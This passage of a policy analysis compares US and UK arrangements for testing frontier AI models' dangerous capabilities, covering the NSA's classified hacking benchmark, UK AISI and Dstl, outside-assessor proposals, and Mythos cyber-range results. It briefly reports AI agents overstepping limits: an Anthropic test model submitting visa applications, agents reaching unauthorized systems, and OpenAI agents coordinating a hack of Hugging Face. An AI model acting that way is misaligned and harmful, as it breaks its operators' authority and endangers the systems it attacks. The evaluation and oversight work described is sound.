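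These events complicate the case for the NSA. The commerce secretary had taken two models off the market without the NSA's classified benchmark, which did not yet exist. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, so the agency responsible for judging these models could not guarantee its access to one of them. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

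### Declining the program but not the label

Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected on the day of the signing that the system was only partly voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. The NSA applies the label using a classified benchmark that the developer cannot see or contest. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so officials decide whether to share them. Ropes & Gray added that companies may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public will not get the usual chance to comment on the criteria.

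The label could hurt a company even if it created no legal duty. A hospital might hesitate to buy a model that the NSA considered unusually good at hacking, and a foreign government might block it. Ropes & Gray also expects that if most large developers join the voluntary program, those that stay out will face informal pressure.

The order itself contains some answers to Koopman. A developer can ask for a determination while it is still building a model, so the label need not come as a surprise. The label carries no penalty, and section 2 treats it partly as a recommendation, because agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models, where appropriate, to defend themselves. If a developer refused access to an unreleased model, the NSA would have nothing to test and would find it hard to label the model. Koopman's objection therefore applies mainly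 after release, when the agency can use the model as any customer could.

Cairncross defends the voluntary approach on grounds of speed. At the Black Hat security conference in August, he argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours and called for a "flexible, adaptable structure" instead, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). That is a reasonable argument against a long public rulemaking, but it does not address what a developer can do if they think the NSA has made a mistake. The agency could hear appeals from engineers with clearances while keeping its criteria secret, but the order includes no appeal procedure of this kind.

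Other critics worry that the system is too easy to avoid. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting details of unreleased models in federal systems would give attackers a new target. The order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the new work.

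### The August framework

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, in early August, a White House official said agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time and were discussing what to do next. The White House did not publish the text, so outsiders cannot check how a company requests a determination, what protects its trade secrets, or what testers do if they find a serious danger on the thirtieth day.

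One important term became public: the White House told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov. The same day, Cairncross told the Black Hat audience that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth." The administration values open models because they are cheap and useful to researchers, and because users can run them without sending sensitive information to another company.

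Excluding open-weight models weakens the argument that the NSA should lead because it has to see hacking tools before adversaries do. Early access would help the NSA most with these models, since adversaries will be able to download and keep them. The exclusion matters less while closed models are the most capable hacking tools. Even without it, the NSA would struggle to get early access to every open-weight model, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would be unlikely to submit theirs.

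Kosiba's remarks three weeks later did not show that the program was fully working. He mentioned many conversations with frontier developers but did not name the companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Only some of these would help the NSA judge a model before its release. By August the agency clearly had the authority to lead, but there was little public evidence of how it was using that authority.

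### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord on developing the technology. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing," but his administration has not explained how it will monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Executive Order 14409 at least assumes that government testers will examine some models themselves.

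The following Sunday, October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). None of its four leaders comes from Commerce. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chairman, and the others are Michael from the Pentagon, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

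The force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first decisions. The president's science advisers will write a report on risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on "model control and accountability." Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the September accord. The spring plan for an evaluation center under the director of national intelligence had failed, but five months later the person in that office was leading the administration's AI task force.

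Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. A benchmark like the NSA's might miss such behavior because it measures how well a model can hack in a controlled trial, while an incident report describes what a model did on a real network.

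The NSA's expertise only partly justifies this arrangement. Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, not a codebreaker, and he has been trying to get frontier models for the military. Anthropic would report its failures to a senior official in the department that designated it a supply-chain risk. Companies report problems more readily to an organization they trust, which was Commerce's argument against the intelligence agencies in the spring.

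### CAISI's remaining role

CAISI still has its agreements with developers, and the new system partly builds on them. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order as largely an expansion of those agreements to more agencies. But some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The same article said CAISI would probably continue to evaluate models and work with other agencies, though officials including Cairncross had told it to stop publishing its reports.

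CAISI's influence has depended on the people around it. Axios reported that in mid-June, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was discussing access to advanced models at the G7 summit. Fall resigned after a few months in the job. ABC News reported in November that the center still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was also its acting director.

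The planned transfer of three senior CAISI officials to the White House could further weaken Commerce's control. But in October Reuters described the center as playing a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. By November the White House arrangement was informal, according to two former officials cited by the Associated Press. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute the center's findings, while others hoped that being closer to Trump would bring it more attention and money.

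CAISI and the NSA also continue to work together. Horizon reported in June that the NSA's AI Security Center was working with CAISI on evaluations. On October 20, the two centers, CISA and other agencies issued public guidance on what to do when an AI agent takes a significant action that its user did not intend, especially during testing. Examples include an agent reaching an unauthorized system, moving sensitive data or exploiting a flaw to break in (NSA, 2026). The guidance contains ten practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from such incidents.

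CAISI has more room to lead on risks other than hacking. Executive Order 14409 does not give the NSA director any decision about a model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, and CAISI is still in charge of unclassified tests for both under its remit.

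## The British arrangement and sharing among allies

In Britain, the civilian institute UK AISI tests frontier models and publishes its research, with defense and intelligence bodies as partners. Official descriptions of UK AISI mention no British agency with a power like the NSA director's to decide which models pass a hacking threshold.

UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department. He moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute remains in a civilian department but is now much closer to the prime minister.

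### The reasons for a security focus

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications," according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. These risks included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

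Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave more reasons in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that AI systems had improved steadily over the previous 18 months at the capabilities most relevant to national security. His department was already dealing with bias through other programs, and he thought the public expected an institute like this one to concentrate on security. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed." The American framework of August 2026, by contrast, left out open-weight models.

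The government also had an economic motive. It hoped that public confidence in AI would increase its use, and on the day of the renaming it announced an agreement with Anthropic on public services and economic growth. Kyle's department was therefore seeking Anthropic's cooperation while its own institute tested the company's models.

Kyle explained the institute's new focus but did not say why a civilian department should run it, though some advantages are easy to infer. A civilian body can publish more freely, and developers may be more willing to show it their models. It can also study the loss of human control over models. Kyle's letter treats this as a future risk, and studying it is not an obvious job for a weapons laboratory.

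### What Dstl contributes

Kyle's letter contains the most specific official statement on Dstl. He wrote that UK AISI's scientists work with it to assess "the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI." The February announcement was vaguer and used the future tense, stating that the institute "will" partner with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier models.

Both organizations were already partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a program the government announced in November 2024 to study how AI affects national security. It started with £8.22 million of public money, according to Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead*. Other partners included the University of Oxford and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

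The phrase "dual-use scientific capabilities" suggests that the joint work covers chemistry and biology, which would fit Dstl's work at Porton Down. This is an inference, and the joint work may be broader, since UK AISI lists Dstl among government partners with expertise in "AI and cyber risks." In the chemistry test described earlier, a Dstl specialist could tell UK AISI which step of a synthesis beginners usually fail at, so that the graders would not give high marks to a plan that skipped it.

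Neither the letter nor the announcement names a model that the two organizations have tested together. Neither says whether Dstl's staff can use unreleased models, or whether the Ministry of Defence may use the findings for its own purposes. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning toward military use of frontier AI. Kyle's wording covers only assessing what a model can do, not its use by British forces.

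### The National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the government, companies and the public on defending their networks. It is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, so UK AISI has a partner with access to intelligence on real attacks. But the NCSC's job is defense, and it does much of its work in public.

Official sources document three kinds of joint work. Both organizations belong to LASR. They have also worked together on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers, which the AI Security Institute lists beside its own test of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. In October 2026 they were working on how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

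UK AISI would naturally measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the NCSC would work out what that means for British networks. If UK AISI found that a new version of Gemini could break into a common type of hospital system, the NCSC could check how many hospitals use that system and tell them what to fix first. The public accounts are consistent with this division of labor but do not describe it explicitly. It is also unclear from them whether the NCSC sees UK AISI's results before a model's release, when a warning would be most useful.

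The same Cabinet Office announcement reported that two pilot projects using frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. It did not specify how much of that work UK AISI or the NCSC did.

### How results reach ministers

UK AISI has several routes to ministers. It publishes research that anyone in government can read. According to Beaumont, it also ran exercises and briefings with "national security partners" in 2025 to help them plan for new AI abilities and coordinate faster in a crisis.

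Another route has been through people with two jobs. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new group at the center of government that leads on AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Having one person hold both jobs is a fast way to get a finding to the prime minister, but it depends on that person. The government had not chosen her successor as adviser when it announced the change.

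The institute can also write to the prime minister directly. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, did so on November 29, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee the same day and warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute held that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

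How results reach the Ministry of Defence is less clear. They probably go through Dstl, and defense officials may attend the briefings that Beaumont mentioned. Kyle's letter does not describe how a finding would get from Dstl's scientists to the defense secretary or to commanders. It also sets no deadline comparable to the 30 days that Biden's memorandum gives for sharing test results.

### Agreements with allies

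Kyle told Parliament in February 2025 that Britain would share the institute's research with its allies, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The British and American institutes had already signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and transfer staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

Under the agreement, the two institutes tested models before their release. They published joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December. The collaboration continued after both institutes were renamed, and in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described security testing they had done with the two institutes.

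Joint testing lets each institute check the other's work. If the British testers get Gemini to complete a simulated attack and the Americans do not, the Americans learn that their weak prompting may have led them to underestimate the model. But the developer still has to agree to give both institutes access.

The memorandum that Britain and Australia announced on May 25, 2026, is more limited. The two countries' institutes will share information on frontier models' abilities, including their use in cyberattacks and in defense, and will develop testing practices together. They may also exchange staff. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* does not mention shared access to unreleased models, which was part of the American agreement, and gives no role to either country's defense bodies. Australia can learn from a British test, but the announcement does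 not guarantee that it can repeat the test on the same model before release.

The widest arrangement is an international network of institutes that Britain helped to launch in 2024. In 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits, because methods are what the members can most easily share. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar institutes in 10 other countries, many of which had British help. It also reports that several of these institutes, and independent evaluators in the United States, use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running tests.

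Allies can share software much more easily than models or secrets. An institute in Tokyo can run the same exercise in Inspect as one in London, and neither needs a security clearance. But a network with this many members is poorly suited to sharing classified test questions, so work that depends on them probably goes through older intelligence partnerships.

### The American hold on new models

In 2026 the American side of this cooperation became less dependable. The June export controls on Anthropic applied to any foreign national, which on its face included British government testers. That month the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch, the first time Washington had asked this of an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

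Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on September 9 that Anthropic had not given UK AISI Mythos 5.1 to test, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished with them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

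A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing a model with partners, "because they're American companies," and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The argument makes sense for a model that can find unknown software flaws, since somebody could steal or misuse each additional copy. It is less convincing when the partner is an ally whose hospitals and banks run much of the same software and also need time to repair it.

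The administration reversed the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Mythos 5.1, because the institute already lacked access to that model on September 9, and the reversal came too late for testing before the launch.

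The public evidence does not show that classified testing caused any of this. The White House made the request, and the stated reason was the order of review. Stan's account does not mention Executive Order 14409 or the NSA's benchmark. The NSA may well have been among the reviewers Britain had to wait for, but that is a guess.

Classified testing could still reduce what UK AISI learns, even when it has access to the model. The 2024 agreement links it with CAISI, whose results are mostly unclassified. If the NSA does the most revealing tests of hacking ability, its findings would most naturally go to GCHQ, and the NCSC would then have to decide what UK AISI's staff could see. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes that the institute has recruited partly from the intelligence agencies, so some staff may have the necessary clearances. No public account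 describes findings being shared this way, and if they are, the arrangement is probably secret.

Britain has no law requiring developers to share their models with UK AISI, and the most important models are American. This weakness, which has little to do with secrecy, also became apparent in September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access and do more in areas such as verifying how companies have built and tested their systems. That work would be useful, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

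### Who is responsible?

France built a security role into its evaluation institute from the start. The National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) dates from early 2025. The prime minister's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security steers it together with a directorate of the economy ministry. INESIA connects four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency (part of the secretariat), the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, and a government office of data specialists. It is not a separate legal entity.

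French officials therefore know which two offices are supposed to settle a dispute between the testers, although those offices can also disagree with each other. The secretariat coordinates ministries and is not a military command, so the French arrangement does not put the armed forces in charge either. Britain's transfer of UK AISI to the Cabinet Office made the two systems more alike, since both institutes now answer to the center of government. But the British changes did not give a defense or security office a steering role.

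Responsibility in Britain is spread more widely:

| Body | Where it belongs | Part in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office | Tests models and develops safeguards |
| NCSC | GCHQ | Leads on technical advice about cybersecurity |
| Dstl | Ministry of Defence | Helps assess dual-use scientific abilities |
| Criminal misuse team | UK AISI, working with the Home Office | Studies fraud, child abuse images and other crime |
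| Cybersecurity policy officials | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Set wider cybersecurity policy |

Kyle made UK AISI Britain's lead tester, but it is less clear who decides what a result means. UK AISI might conclude that Gemini gave a novice only slight help with a nerve agent, while Dstl's chemists thought the help was serious. The public documents contain no rule for settling such a disagreement or for telling Google which view is the government's. The American order does name a decision-maker, but only for hacking.

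A single lead agency would also have drawbacks. Dstl, for example, would be an odd choice to judge models that deceive their users. Partnership lets each body work on what it knows best, and a finding can reach the prime minister without one agency filtering it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a London audience in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that he now has a seat at the cabinet table. In principle, he or Burnham could settle a dispute between departments.

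The reorganization may have made this harder in the short term. SC Magazine UK reported that UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office and cybersecurity policy moved to the culture department, so the officials who measure models' hacking ability and those who write cybersecurity policy now work for different ministers. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving the old department's responsibilities would create more uncertainty and a loss of focus. At the end of November, UK AISI's website still listed it under the old department.

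Unclear responsibility would matter most in an emergency. The Cabinet Office warned in October that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. UK AISI might be the first to understand what the agent was doing, the NCSC would know which networks it had entered, and the Ministry of Defence would be responsible for any military network among them. The government was still working out how the three bodies should respond.

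## The case for separation and for outside assessors

Neither a civilian lead nor an NSA lead satisfies everyone. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, distrusts the growing ties between civilian testers, AI companies and defense agencies. It also considers commercial models too unreliable and insecure for military work that puts lives at risk. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, accepts that the NSA should decide which models pass the hacking threshold but wants someone else to run the tests.

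### AI Now's warning

When UK AISI announced its partnership with Dstl in February 2025, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defense, where attackers could exploit weaknesses in the models or extract sensitive training data. But Khlaaf warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" might clear the models before they were ready, and called for independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships."

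That phrase concerns companies rather than the armed forces. The argument that defense work also undermines an institute's independence is mostly implicit but easy to reconstruct. Suppose the Ministry of Defence wanted to use Gemini, and UK AISI found that the model leaked its training data. The institute relies on Google for early access and on Dstl for some of its expertise, and neither Google nor the ministry would welcome the finding. The institute might soften it without being told to.

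UK AISI does depend on companies, since no British law makes them share their models. The effect of its defense ties is harder to establish, and there is no known public example of it softening a result for the Ministry of Defence.

### The comparison with nuclear and aviation safety

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism," or using the vocabulary of safety engineering without following its requirements. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. AI developers have used the term for arguments that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe," without specifying what counts as one or how unlikely it must be.

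The comparison depends partly on the premise that safety can only be judged for a particular use. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft and have no test for vehicles in general. By the same logic, a model's score on puzzles reveals little about whether it can help select targets. This premise is well supported, as the Pentagon's guidance calls for testing a model with its intended users in realistic conditions.

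Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that democratic institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer and a pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that engineers in a democracy should measure risks and leave that decision to others. However, Starr also recommended a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. But his recommendation gave officials a specific limit to debate, and governments have not agreed on one for AI.

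Engineers express such limits as safety integrity levels. At level 3, a safety function may fail at most once in 1,000 times it is needed, and at level 4 at most once in 10,000. A model that handles 99 percent of a headquarters' reports correctly fails once in 100, which is on the boundary between the two least demanding levels, 1 and 2. To be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Dangerous-capability evaluations are not designed to produce that kind of evidence.

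The paper's rejection of average human performance as a safety threshold is more debatable. The reason given is that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to approve a model just because it makes fewer mistakes than an officer. But if the alternative to Gemini is a tired officer who also misses reports, the commander still needs to know how many the officer misses.

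### Commercial models in military use

Other experts share AI Now's doubts about reliability. Robotics researcher Missy Cummings wants government agencies to ban generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon, because its mistakes would kill noncombatants and friendly troops, according to Defense News' *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons," according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Anthropic sells these systems, which makes his admission more credible, but the company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over this use.

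War on the Rocks cited a benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, and summarizing a document is easier than recalling facts. Still, the wide range supports testing each use separately.

Errors also accumulate when one system feeds another. In August 2026 Khlaaf described military targeting as a chain of algorithms, each with its own flaws, whose recommendations people tend to accept without checking, according to Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026). If software transcribes an intercepted call, translates it and identifies the speaker, and each step is independently right 90 percent of the time, all three will be right about 73 percent of the time.

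Separately, Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military systems built on commercial models share their security weaknesses, so someone who plants corrupt data in public training material could affect both. These arguments are strongest against using the models to choose targets and weaker against using them to write summaries that an officer checks. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves insist on judging each use in context.

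The claim that capability tests are replacing military ones has less support. The paper's main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group on generative AI that led to a new unit for rapid experimentation. It also names UK AISI, but that institute's public work does not include approving models for British forces. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf pointed out that the Pentagon had awarded four frontier-model contracts faster than proper testing usually allows, after halving its operational test office. That suggests haste, but it does not show that anyone used a civilian institute's results in place of a military test.

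Later events have undermined the paper's description of dangerous capabilities as "speculative". A year after the paper appeared, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws. Hundreds of OpenAI agents later coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Civilian institutes are therefore measuring real dangers, even if a commander cannot use their results to decide whether to rely on a model.

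Cutting defense ties altogether would make those measurements worse, because civilian institutes lack some of the necessary expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors may be particularly helpful in specialized or classified areas. Khlaaf and Myers West do not demand complete separation either. They want militaries to keep their established standards, and they want new bodies drawn from civil society, legislatures and courts to agree on acceptable risks. They concede that this could take years or decades, and armed forces are already using the models.

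A narrower separation would be easier to achieve. Dstl could help UK AISI measure what a model can do, as long as nobody treated the result as approval for military use.

### Research centers as assessors

In a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA director both sets and applies the threshold, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. A mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Developers also have less reason to volunteer if they cannot tell whether the NSA treats every company alike.

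Liu proposes that federally funded research and development centers run the tests. These are research organizations that contractors, often universities or nonprofits, operate for a federal agency. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41, of which the Energy Department sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10. They began in World War II and include Los Alamos, which helped develop the atomic bomb. Because contractors run them, the centers can avoid many federal restrictions on pay and hiring.

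A center can see sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor cannot. In return, it must be objective, avoid conflicts of interest and fully disclose its activities to its sponsor. It may not use this access to compete with private companies for federal research contracts. Its own contract can last up to five years and be renewed, and one Energy Department laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

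An assessor that Google pays has a reason to keep Google happy. A research center gets its money from its sponsoring agency, so a developer cannot reward it for a convenient result. For private auditors, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes instead that a federal clearinghouse assign them to companies and that industry fees help pay for the system.

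Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their role would be limited:

| Task | Under the order | Under Liu's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Write the classified test | NSA, CISA and the Treasury | No change |
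| Run the test | Government agencies | A research center, under a Defense Department task order |
| Decide whether a model is covered | NSA director | NSA director, using the center's report |
| Choose trusted partners | Developers with the government, without published criteria | Developers with the government, using criteria that NIST publishes |

If Google volunteered Gemini, it would give the model directly to the center. The center would test the model on an isolated network, keep the full logs and report whether it "exceeds threshold," "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined" on each standard. The director could still disagree with its findings. This arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk.

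Liu estimates that the centers could do 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. The program would cost $30 million to $75 million in its first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It would need 38 to 58 staff-years a year, less than 1 percent of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Defense Department's centers. These are rough planning figures, because the department does not publish how much staff time each center has.

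### Criteria for trusted partners

The order does not set criteria for which companies can be trusted partners, even though early access to a covered model is commercially valuable as well as useful for defense. A large bank with political connections might get a model months before a regional hospital that needed it more.

Under the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, take public comments and publish the criteria. A partner would need a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to protect the model, and logs of its use of the model. The public benefit would also have to match the partner's commercial advantage. A company that does business with the developer could still be chosen, but not because of that business.

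Liu cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a warning. It began in 2021 with mostly large technology and security companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and never published clear membership criteria. CISA's advisers later told it to explain how companies could join. Publishing criteria would not require revealing the classified test, so this part of the proposal would be easier to adopt than the research centers.

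### The Brennan Center's concerns

An outside assessor would not resolve most of the worries in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The analysis appeared two weeks after the June order and raises questions about who will do the testing, who will have the final say and who else might influence decisions.

CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the test, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks across government. Agencies and developers might also disagree about how serious a flaw is, and 30 days may be too short to settle the argument and fix the flaw.

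A developer could still release the model but might fear retaliation like the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic, which a federal judge found to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Brennan Center also warned that developers could appeal directly to Trump, and that some had donated large sums to him or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. This suggests developers have an opportunity for influence, but it doesn't show that a donation changed a test result.

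The August testing framework may already contain some of the safeguards that Liu and the Brennan Center want, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on October 13.

The Brennan Center wants Congress to create and fund an independent testing authority, since only Congress can do so. Even an authority created by Congress may offer less protection than it once would have. In its clearinghouse proposal, the federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence.

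### How independent are the centers?

Liu concedes that the research centers are "not perfectly insulated." They are independent of developers, but the Defense Department sponsors all four candidates. According to Gallo, a center's primary sponsor in the department must approve all of the center's work before putting it on contract.

One candidate is especially close to the NSA. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Center for Communications and Computing* describes the center's purpose as research for the NSA's cybersecurity and signals intelligence missions. The NSA sponsors the center, and its head came from the agency. The director of its computing branch was once a deputy technical director of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses. These people are well qualified to test a model's hacking ability, but they would be checking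 their own sponsor's judgment. Leaving this center out would improve the proposal and lose little, since the other three candidates could still do the work.

The sponsor could also come from outside defense. NIST already sponsors one research center, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposed a new one for the Commerce Department.

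Liu's reasons for not using CAISI are less convincing. Liu cites its small budget, but the proposed first-year spending is at least three times the $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI for fiscal 2026, and that money could expand CAISI instead. Liu also argues that authority should stay with national security agencies, but the NSA director would make the final decision in any case, and CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified environments.

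Delay is another problem. If the Defense Department took 10 days to issue a task order and the center needed a week to write its report, only 13 of the 30 days would be left for testing. A standing contract would avoid most of the delay, and the centers already have secure facilities. Liu acknowledges that coordination would take extra time but thinks the added credibility is worth it.

### Signs of lost independence

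If a sponsor persuaded a center to change "exceeds threshold" to "undetermined" without a technical reason, that would be better evidence of lost independence than a partnership with Dstl or a director who once worked at the NSA, neither of which proves it. Liu proposes that the centers preserve their logs and code so that investigators with clearances could compare drafts and repeat the test.

Bias could also appear without any such request. If models that the Pentagon used kept passing while others with similar scores did not, investigators could give two teams the same model under different names and tell only one team that it came from a Pentagon supplier. A consistent difference in their findings would be hard to explain without bias. A center losing work soon after an unwelcome report would also be a bad sign, though one lost contract could have many causes.

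A civilian institute's scope of work and control over publication are easier to observe. White House officials have reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. If so, CAISI has lost some control over what the public sees, but that would not mean anyone has changed its findings. AI Now's fear about Britain would come true if ministers cited a UK AISI evaluation as proof that a model was safe for military use and skipped the operational test.

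## Do the tests need secret knowledge?

The NSA's claim to lead rests largely on knowledge its staff can't publish. Liu's research centers would also run a test that the government had written in secret. A tester may need classified knowledge to write the tasks, to grade the answers, or to work out what a score means for real targets. The amount needed differs greatly between hacking, chemistry and nuclear weapons.

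### Hacking: the tests of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI has measured models' hacking ability since 2023. It often uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In April 2026 the institute ran them on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

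These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to complete control of it. The institute estimated that people would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

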